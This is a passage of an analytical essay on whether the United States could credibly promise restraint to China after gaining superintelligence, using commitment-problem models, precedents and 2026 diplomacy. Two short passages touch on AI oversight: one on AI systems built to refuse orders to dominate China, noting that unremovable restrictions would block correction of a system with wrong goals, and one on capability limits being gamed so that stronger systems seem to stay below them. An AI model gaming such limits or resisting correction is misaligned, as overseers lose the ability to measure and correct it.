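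A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain fails because both sides know that one will later be strong enough to break its promise. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses the idea to explain wars between governments that agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly. A rising country wants to avoid war now, so it promises to be moderate later. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the declining country will have to give way. The declining country foresees this and may attack while it still has a chance. Fearon stresses that it may do so even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

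The same fear applies to a promise of noninterference. The United States could refrain from ever invading China and still use its position to settle Taiwan, trade and much else on its own terms.

One of Fearon's examples is 1914, when the growth of Russian military power alarmed German leaders. Russia might have liked to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have pushed anyway, because Austria would have had to put up with it, so Fearon thinks the promise wasn't worth proposing. He claims only that fear of Russia's growing power made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

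Governments often keep promises because they will need to deal with each other again. Fearon points out that this incentive fails when a betrayal might eliminate the victim, who then couldn't retaliate. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to superintelligence. If a country has a decisive advantage, then by definition the rest of the world can't hold it to its treaties. The essay adds that rivals wouldn't necessarily object to the superintelligence itself. If its owner could guarantee to leave them alone and share the wealth, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

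### A worked example

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most that a rising country can credibly offer. Suppose two countries divide benefits worth 1 each year, and next year's benefits count 0.9 as much as this year's. All the years together are then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The rising country can give up everything this year. From next year it won't settle for less than it could get by force, so it can credibly promise only the remainder:

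largest credible offer = 1 + 0.9 × (10 − *F*)

Here *F* is the total value of what the rising country could secure by force from next year on. Suppose that after winning, the United States could secure 0.95 a year and leave China 0.05. Then *F* is 9.5 and the largest credible offer is 1.45. If fighting now would bring China 0.25 a year after costs, fighting is worth 2.5, so China would do better to fight even if the United States handed over everything for a year.

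These numbers are purely illustrative, but they make it possible to compare different promises:

| What China expects | Total value to China |
|---|---|
| Fight now and get 0.25 a year | 2.5 |
| Everything this year, then 0.05 a year | 1.45 |
| 0.4 a year, with no doubt about the promise | 4 |
| 0.4 this year, then a 50% chance that the promise fails and China gets 0.05 a year | 2.4 |
| 0.6 this year, then the same 50% chance | 3.5 |

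If China fully believes a promise of 0.4 a year, accepting it is easily better than fighting. If China thinks the United States is only 50% likely to keep the promise, fighting is slightly better. China would accept only if it put that chance at 52% or more. A more generous promise can make up for some doubt, as the last row shows, but the United States would also gain more by breaking it, so China might believe it less. Aschenbrenner's sequence therefore depends on whether China believes the promise as well as how much it offers.

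The result also depends heavily on how much fighting is worth to China. Suppose that by waiting, China expects to get 0.4 this year and 0.05 a year afterwards, which comes to 0.85. If fear of nuclear retaliation made fighting worth less than 0.85, China would wait even if it didn't trust the promise.

Uncertainty about superintelligence also lowers the confidence China needs in the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to threaten China's survival. Suppose China sees a 40% chance that superintelligence won't be decisive, in which case it gets its 0.4 a year regardless. It then needs only about 21% confidence in the American promise to prefer waiting. Patell and Guest reasonably conclude that modest reassurance could be enough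 under realistic uncertainty. However, Aschenbrenner would make the offer only after most of that uncertainty had gone.

### What could make the promise credible?

Most of the usual ways of showing good faith work badly here. The United States could pay a large sum up front, but Patell and Guest show that this would reveal little about its intentions. An America that planned to dominate China would also pay, because it would gain even more from getting through the dangerous years without a war. The penalty for breaking the promise has to exceed the gain. In the example, the United States would gain 0.35 a year by leaving China 0.05 instead of 0.4. That is worth 3.5 in total, or three and a half years of everything the two countries have to divide. Damage to America's reputation is unlikely to outweigh that gain, especially if superintelligence has made the country less dependent on others.

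The surest remedy is to leave China a working nuclear deterrent. The United States would have to limit its missile defences and not build weapons that could find China's submarines and mobile missiles. If the losses from war then meant that the United States could secure only 0.6 a year by force, its largest credible offer would rise from 1.45 to 4.6. Patell and Guest note some precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even when this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

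If China kept a working nuclear deterrent, American cities would stay vulnerable and the United States couldn't dictate terms to Beijing. Katzke and Futerman observe that if deterrence still works after superintelligence arrives, the advantage isn't decisive. The United States could still be two years ahead in AI and use the time for safety, but it would lose the overwhelming superiority that is supposed to make China negotiate. China would also worry that the United States could change its mind and use superintelligence to build the missing weapons within months. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A nuclear deterrent would also do little to protect China from lesser interference such as a trade embargo, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over one.

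The United States would give up much less by granting its allies a veto. Situational Awareness expects the democratic allies to provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence. A legal veto might slow the United States down in an emergency, but it would leave the American lead intact. It would therefore do little to reassure China, which would hardly regard Britain and Japan as neutral. An ally that depends on the United States may also surrender its veto, as Britain did in January 1948 when it gave up its right of consent under the Quebec Agreement. Vetoes would mean more if the allies physically controlled some of the computers, but then the United States would give up part of its lead to them.

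Sharing control of computing hardware goes further. Fearon notes that a rising country may gain by giving away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In the European balance of power, countries that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Patell and Guest suggest a version for AI, in which the United States keeps many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. If the United States attacked China, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement could last indefinitely, so the United States couldn't simply wait to get its chips back.

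Putting chips abroad would weaken the American lead in proportion to their number, and might make it easier to steal the systems running on them. It also contradicts Aschenbrenner's plan to build the largest clusters in the United States. If the United States could disarm China, it might also be able to recapture the chips, though it would have to do both at once. It could also reduce the harm of losing them by building more chips at home.

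Foreign inspectors inside the Project would have to check that its AI systems couldn't or wouldn't threaten China, and that the United States had no other systems elsewhere. Even if they managed this without exposing the secrets that keep the United States ahead, they couldn't stop a breach. They could warn China of one, but the warning would help only if China could still respond. Inspection therefore works best alongside a deterrent or chips held abroad.

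The United States could transfer benefits early, while China was still strong enough to insist on them, and it couldn't later take back something like a cure for cancer. But in the example, even a year of all the benefits isn't enough, so early transfers solve the problem only if they make China better able to look after itself later. Advanced chips and defensive weapons would do this by reducing the American lead and protecting China from American power, while medicines would barely do either.

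The most ambitious idea is to build AI systems that uphold the treaty themselves. Developers already write specifications for how their systems should behave, and Patell and Guest suggest including respect for other countries' sovereignty. The system would then refuse to help dominate China even if the president ordered it to. Rendall and colleagues also list binding commitments among the ways AGI might promote peace. If such a system worked, the United States could keep its lead and its defences and give up only the ability to use AI against China's independence.

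At present, the United States couldn't reassure China by building restrictions into its AI system. Developers can't make their systems refuse reliably, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo much of the training that produces refusals. The system would also have to pass its restrictions on to every successor it helped design. Even then, it might do harmless-looking research that people could turn into a weapon without its help. Making the restrictions permanent would also put the United States itself at risk, because nobody could correct the system if it turned out to have the wrong goals.

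American law could make such a promise somewhat harder to break. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert or automated one. But presidents have found ways around such rules. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and so were not covered by the law that limits unauthorised military action to 60 days.

The remedies most likely to convince China either leave it with real power over the United States or depend on technology that doesn't exist. This follows from Powell's formula, in which the rising country can credibly offer more only if it can secure less by force. The United States could still have a lead long enough for a safety pause, but it can't both dominate China completely and make a promise that China has strong reasons to believe.

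### What precedents could China cite?

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's chemical weapons and its nuclear programme, and the United States later restored full diplomatic relations. In 2011 NATO aircraft, including American ones, helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's government said at the time that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to attack. American officials can reply that Gaddafi was threatening a massacre, that the UN Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians, and that his nuclear programme was nowhere near a bomb. The United States had also never promised to protect his rule whatever he did. But Chinese leaders would notice that the United States found a reason to intervene once a weakened government faced a revolt, which is when the Communist Party would most want noninterference.

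In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. In return, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The case shows how little protection a written promise from a much stronger country may offer, though Russia was the signatory that broke the promise not to use force. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so it is unclear how well they would have protected it.

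The Iran nuclear deal is the most awkward precedent for the United States. In 2015 Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The balance of power had barely changed, but the United States had elected a president who thought the deal was bad. Patell and Guest call this danger a type shift, meaning that a government's intentions change because its leaders do, or because the same leaders come to want different things.

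If a participant in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal reported a serious violation, UN sanctions on Iran would automatically return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States faced nothing comparable to this "snapback", and Iran's main remedy was to stop complying. It did so gradually from 2019, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites. China saw all this as a party to the deal.

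These countries were all far weaker than China is now, so the comparisons are imperfect. But China's current strength isn't reassuring, because Aschenbrenner's offer would come after China had become weak.

### When has the United States held back?

The best counterexample is the American nuclear monopoly. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States shrank its armed forces from about 12 million people to under 2 million and did not use the bomb to impose terms on Moscow. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and British supplied the city by air instead of trying to fight their way in. But the United States had few bombs and a Soviet army to worry about in Europe, so it is hard to tell whether it acted from restraint or caution. Its decision not to attack China's nuclear sites in 1964 is better evidence, because its advantage over China was far greater, though officials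 worried about the likely consequences then too.

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the United States practised *strategic restraint* after the Second World War, accepting limits on its power so that weaker countries would cooperate willingly. Through NATO, the United Nations and new economic institutions, it gave other governments regular ways to influence its decisions and made it harder for itself to dominate or abandon them. In return, it got an order that others had less reason to resist and that might outlast its superiority. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at this because foreign governments can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

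This supports the idea that a winner may see restraint as being in its own interest. A United States with superintelligence might prefer a stable world full of prosperous trading partners to ruling a resentful one. But in 1945 Washington needed its allies' bases, troops and markets for its contest with the Soviet Union, and superintelligence might let it do without all three. The institutions also restrained the United States unevenly. In 2003 it invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation.

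Ikenberry's evidence is strongest for American allies, but China would be a defeated rival. The United States treated West Germany and Japan generously, but only after they had surrendered unconditionally and the occupiers had remade their political systems. Chinese leaders might expect the same treatment and still do almost anything to avoid it.

### Would a beaten China accept anyway?

Situational Awareness assumes that a beaten China will have no alternative, which gives Aschenbrenner a strong reply to all this. A country that has lost can have reason to sign a deal even if it doesn't trust the winner, because refusing may be worse. Suppose that resisting after an American victory would leave China with 0.02 a year, worth 0.2 in total. A promise of 0.4 a year that had only a 10% chance of being kept, and otherwise left China with 0.05 a year, would be worth 0.85 in total, so China should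 accept it.

Beaten countries have behaved this way. In November 1918 Germany accepted an armistice on the understanding that peace would follow President Wilson's moderate Fourteen Points. The Treaty of Versailles the next year was much harsher, but Germany had already given up much of its weaponry and the Allies were still blockading its ports, so it signed under protest.

The reply explains why China would accept the deal after losing, but not why it would let itself lose. Before an American victory, China can still fight, sabotage the Project, steal its work or race harder, and the example puts the value of fighting at 2.5. If China expects to end up with a doubtful promise worth 0.85, it has a strong reason to act first. Even a promise of 0.6 a year, at the same 10% odds, would be worth only about 1. And the more certain Aschenbrenner is that a defeated China would have to sign anything,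 the less Chinese leaders can expect from the terms.

During those years, the promise itself does little to hold China back. Aschenbrenner has to hope that China fears American retaliation, can't do the Project enough damage, or doubts that superintelligence will be decisive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will hold power after AGI. Commitments of this kind are probably among them, because the American government has a reason to accept limits on the winner only while it might still lose.

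## Does seeking the lead first shut out an agreement that could be had sooner?

If countries find it easier to accept limits while nobody knows who will win, the best time to bargain is before the United States has won. Aschenbrenner would have the United States race during those years instead. His critics think this would waste the opportunity, and that an open American bid for dominance could also destroy whatever chance of an agreement existed.

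An American bid for the lead could convince Chinese leaders that they have to race too, and discredit the officials who had advised them not to. American proposals for restraint would look like attempts to keep China in second place. The United States would also have less reason to make concessions as its lead grew.

The damage depends on how close the two countries were to an agreement beforehand. In the trust dilemma where racing alone is worth 12 but carries a 25% risk of disaster, China should hold back only if it thinks the United States is more than 50% likely to do the same. American talk of victory that lowered China's estimate from 60% to 40% would therefore prevent an agreement. With the payoffs in The Manhattan Trap, China needs only 11% confidence, so the same talk would change nothing. It would also change nothing if China had never put the chance above 5%, because China would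 not have held back anyway.

### Is China already racing?

Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that a Western attempt to win "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner expects China to make an all-out effort once it understands what is at stake, whatever Americans say. If he is right, announcing the aim of winning does little harm.

China's ambition in AI is older than Aschenbrenner's essays. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But "AI Plus", the government's main AI policy since August 2025, sets targets for using the technology, with adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, AGI matters less to China's leading developers than to American ones, and China treats AI as a means rather than an end.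 AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation because small, cheap models are easier to use in factories.

Other evidence points to a Chinese drive for AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said Alibaba's goal was superintelligence. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argue in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that Wuhan is spreading AI through its industry and government partly to reach AGI, because AI systems can learn from working in the physical world. If they are right,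 AI Plus doesn't show that China lacks interest in AGI.

Most likely, several Chinese companies are racing for AGI while the state puts most of its effort into applications. There is no public sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Project, and a secret one would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that some of the loudest warnings about China in Washington came from people with something to sell. Alexandr Wang, for example, whose company Scale AI was winning Pentagon contracts at the time, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

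More than two years of American talk about winning haven't set off the all-out race that Tegmark predicts. But this only partly tests his prediction, because the United States hasn't built the Project either. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that China's choice will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of AI progress and the difficulty of catching up. If so, gathering the best American researchers in a desert compound would do much more than a speech to convince Beijing that it had to race.

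### Who wins the argument in Beijing?

A few months after *Situational Awareness* came out, a reply titled *Panda vs. Eagle* argued that the West should help the cautious voices in Beijing. It lists Yin Hejun, the science minister, and Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI programme, among the opponents of restraint. The cautious voices include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computer science's Turing Award, and Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI governance. Both have warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity.

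*Panda vs. Eagle* cites signs that the cautious side was winning for the time being. In June 2024 President Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work, and the next month, according to the paper, Xi put AI risk "front and centre" at a Central Committee meeting. That phrase overstates the attention AI risk received, since AI safety took up a short passage in the meeting's very long decision on reform.

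Chinese leaders still call for caution after two more years of American talk of an AI race. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Two months earlier, China had launched an international AI organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). But the country that is behind gives up little by calling for caution, because any slowdown would help it catch up.

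A Chinese decision to restrain its own companies would be better evidence. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most powerful models, because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had worried them. Such limits could be a safety measure or a way to keep useful weapons in China.

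Nobody outside the party leadership knows enough about these debates to measure how American statements affect them. But the reaction to Mythos suggests that American capability can strengthen the case for caution in Beijing, even if American rhetoric weakens it.

### Offers that look like containment

The critics' best evidence is that Beijing rejected Amodei's September 2026 slowdown plan, which paired restraint with tighter chip controls. That month Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

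But Beijing would have grounds for suspicion even if no American had ever spoken of dominance. The United States is ahead, so any freeze would keep it ahead. The alternative is to let China catch up first, but Friedman thinks Washington would refuse. He argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that whatever makes a deal attractive to one government tends to make it unacceptable to the other. A longer American lead would worsen this problem, but it already exists.

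A lead also affects what Washington will offer. Just before he met Xi in September, President Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global rules in Shenzhen in November, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Trump might well have refused without a lead, since he also told the UN that he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But a lead of several months gave him a reason to refuse, and a two-year lead would strengthen that reason.

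### What have the two governments agreed so far?

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2023, and unofficial contacts began earlier. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Washington-based Brookings Institution since October 2019.

| When and where | What each side wanted | What resulted |
|---|---|---|
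| November 2023, Bletchley Park and near San Francisco | Both wanted to discuss AI risks | A joint declaration with other countries, then a promise by Biden and Xi to open official talks |
| May 2024, Geneva | The US complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and China about American restrictions | No announced agreement |
| November 2024, Lima | The US wanted nuclear powers to keep AI out of launch decisions | Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons |
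| May 2026, Beijing | The US wanted to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals, and China wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls | A promise of official AI talks |
| July 2026, Chengdu | The US wanted action on distillation, which China defended as standard practice | No concrete commitments |
| September 2026, New York and Washington | The US wanted notice of AI incidents, and China wanted looser chip controls | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents |
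| November 2026, Shenzhen | The US wanted to compare ways of testing models, and China wanted coordination on AI risks | An understanding that people must be involved in major military operations |

The September agreement set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name is misleading because the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence" and persuaded Beijing to use the term too. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents either side would have to report.

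The November understanding goes further than the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account in an interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's report, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for human control of AI but no military commitment. Neither government has announced a way to check that the other is complying.

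These talks show that the two governments can reach agreements on AI long before either has a decisive lead. But none of the agreements limits what either country may build, so they don't show that the two could agree to stop. Aschenbrenner's argument is about promises that a country would gain enormously by breaking, but neither side would gain much by failing to report an incident.

The talks could still make a larger agreement easier. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs in September, but cites analysts who think the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Before the talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms, such as "frontier AI model". A treaty limiting such models would need that definition.

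### Does China concede anything without pressure?

Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that China talks because the United States is strong. In May, Beijing was trying to prolong a trade truce and head off new export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). In September, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests. Washington can offer these concessions only because it imposed or threatened the controls. It has also put off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, which it could still threaten to do.

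Mythos also supports their case. Analysts expected Beijing to make it a priority in the talks, along with how Washington would control later models. An American system with frightening abilities gave China a reason to negotiate, much as Aschenbrenner would predict, but it did so when the American lead was well under a year.

Pressure hasn't stopped the talks either. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Three days later Xi and Trump met and reached the understanding on military AI. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the improved relationship, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the summit. There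 is no sign that the restrictions won a concession, and American complaints about distillation hadn't produced one in Chengdu.

Pressure gives a government bargaining power only if it is willing to ease that pressure in return for something. Aschenbrenner wants chip controls because they protect the lead, so under his plan Washington couldn't relax them until the race was over. A government that wanted an early deal could offer to relax the same controls in return for limits it could verify. That offer may lose value over time. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

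The United States could also talk seriously while it competes, as NATO did with its missiles in 1979. Talks can help even a country that intends to win. According to former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, April 2025) appealed to Trump's wish to be a peacemaker and urged him to make an AI deal with China. The United States would give up little by exploring a deal unless it had to slow down first.

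### Plans that put the bargain earlier

Several people and groups share Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence may come soon but would bargain at a different time. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, recommends an early deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would also come early. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests an emergency convention once AI reaches certain thresholds. In the same series, the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a coalition that could benefit outsiders immediately. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits while they compete.

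| Plan | When the bargain happens | What should make China agree |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's sequence | Once the United States is clearly going to win | It has no alternative |
| Plan A | Before the intelligence explosion | Fear of uncontrolled AI, and time to catch up |
| MIRI's treaty | As soon as possible | Fear of superintelligence, whoever builds it |
| Forethought's convention | When AI passes set thresholds | An American pause, and the evident danger |
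| MacAskill's coalition | From the coalition's founding onwards | AI services, trade and a share of the profits, or exclusion from all three |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Repeatedly, during the competition | Nothing specific, since the proposal is for companies |

In Plan A, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They spend the decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power more widely. AI still transforms the economy, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. *Introducing Plan A*, by a Plan A contributor, calls a joint system of AI regulation the plan's linchpin.

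Friedman objects that Plan A wins China over by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the front. Washington would probably reject all of that. But these concessions would also make the deal believable, because a China that was nearly level could still respond if the United States broke its word. Plan A deals with the commitment problem better than Aschenbrenner does, but its terms are much less acceptable to American politicians.

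MIRI's treaty would set up a coalition led by the United States and China to stop large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence. China wouldn't have to trust an American superintelligence, because nobody would build one. The limit on training is well below what today's leading models required, so both countries would have to stop work they already do. The drafters acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. A disaster or a frightening new model might create it, but by then automated researchers could have made the treaty much harder to enforce.

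Forethought's proposed convention would try to use such a moment. When AI crossed the thresholds, the United States would pause its most advanced work for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties for the intelligence explosion. The lead that CAISI measured in 2026 would be large enough to allow this pause. By then, governments would take the danger more seriously than they do now, and nobody would yet have won the race.

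A month is very little time to negotiate AI treaties. The conference that wrote the UN Charter took two months in 1945, even though the great powers had largely worked out a draft the year before. Governments could prepare AI treaties in advance, but then much of the bargaining would still have to happen early. They would also need thresholds that no company or government could quietly redefine, and Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work.

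### A coalition with an open offer

MacAskill's coalition is the closest to Aschenbrenner's alliance of democracies. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban advanced training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

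The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. For major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least two-thirds of the founders. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and each founder's leaders could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the founders would also hold separate encrypted parts of the weights. These measures would restrain the United States much more firmly than Aschenbrenner expects allies to.

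China could join the project by buying a stake, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. If China stayed outside but stopped training the most advanced models, it would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade AI products, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some equity. These terms resemble Aschenbrenner's, but China could consider them while it still had other options, and nobody would have to prove the race was over.

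The equity that MacAskill's plan offers China looks like a poor reward for giving up advanced AI. He reserves 10% of the project for countries that accept the rules, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9%. The plan therefore relies heavily on the threat of exclusion from AI trade, which Beijing would probably call containment. MacAskill concedes that this kind of project is less likely to include China than one led by the UN, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. He describes the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong.

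His treaty is also temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A temporary treaty is easier to sign now, but the United States might negotiate the permanent terms from a position of overwhelming strength, unless the shutdown switches and divided weights still restrained it.

### Limits without waiting for a treaty

Altman and Brockman published their proposal on 30 November 2026. Under it, companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

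They suggested measuring AI by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, and that they could then make more powerful systems without appearing to approach the limit.

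Even with a better measure, an agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. If the Americans stopped at a limit and the Chinese didn't, the American lead would disappear. But if the limit were set at the American frontier, Chinese developers would need some months to reach it. Governments could use that time to negotiate a joint limit, and China would be bargaining over a limit that American companies already observed.

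Amodei wants governments to start with an easier agreement. At the Security Council in September, he proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to verify each other's promises and a global alert system. Tegmark would have each country first adopt safety standards in its own interest. The United States and China could then align their standards and press other countries to adopt them. Tegmark's plan avoids a difficult opening bargain, but only if each government thinks uncontrolled AGI is too dangerous to build even when its rival might build it first.
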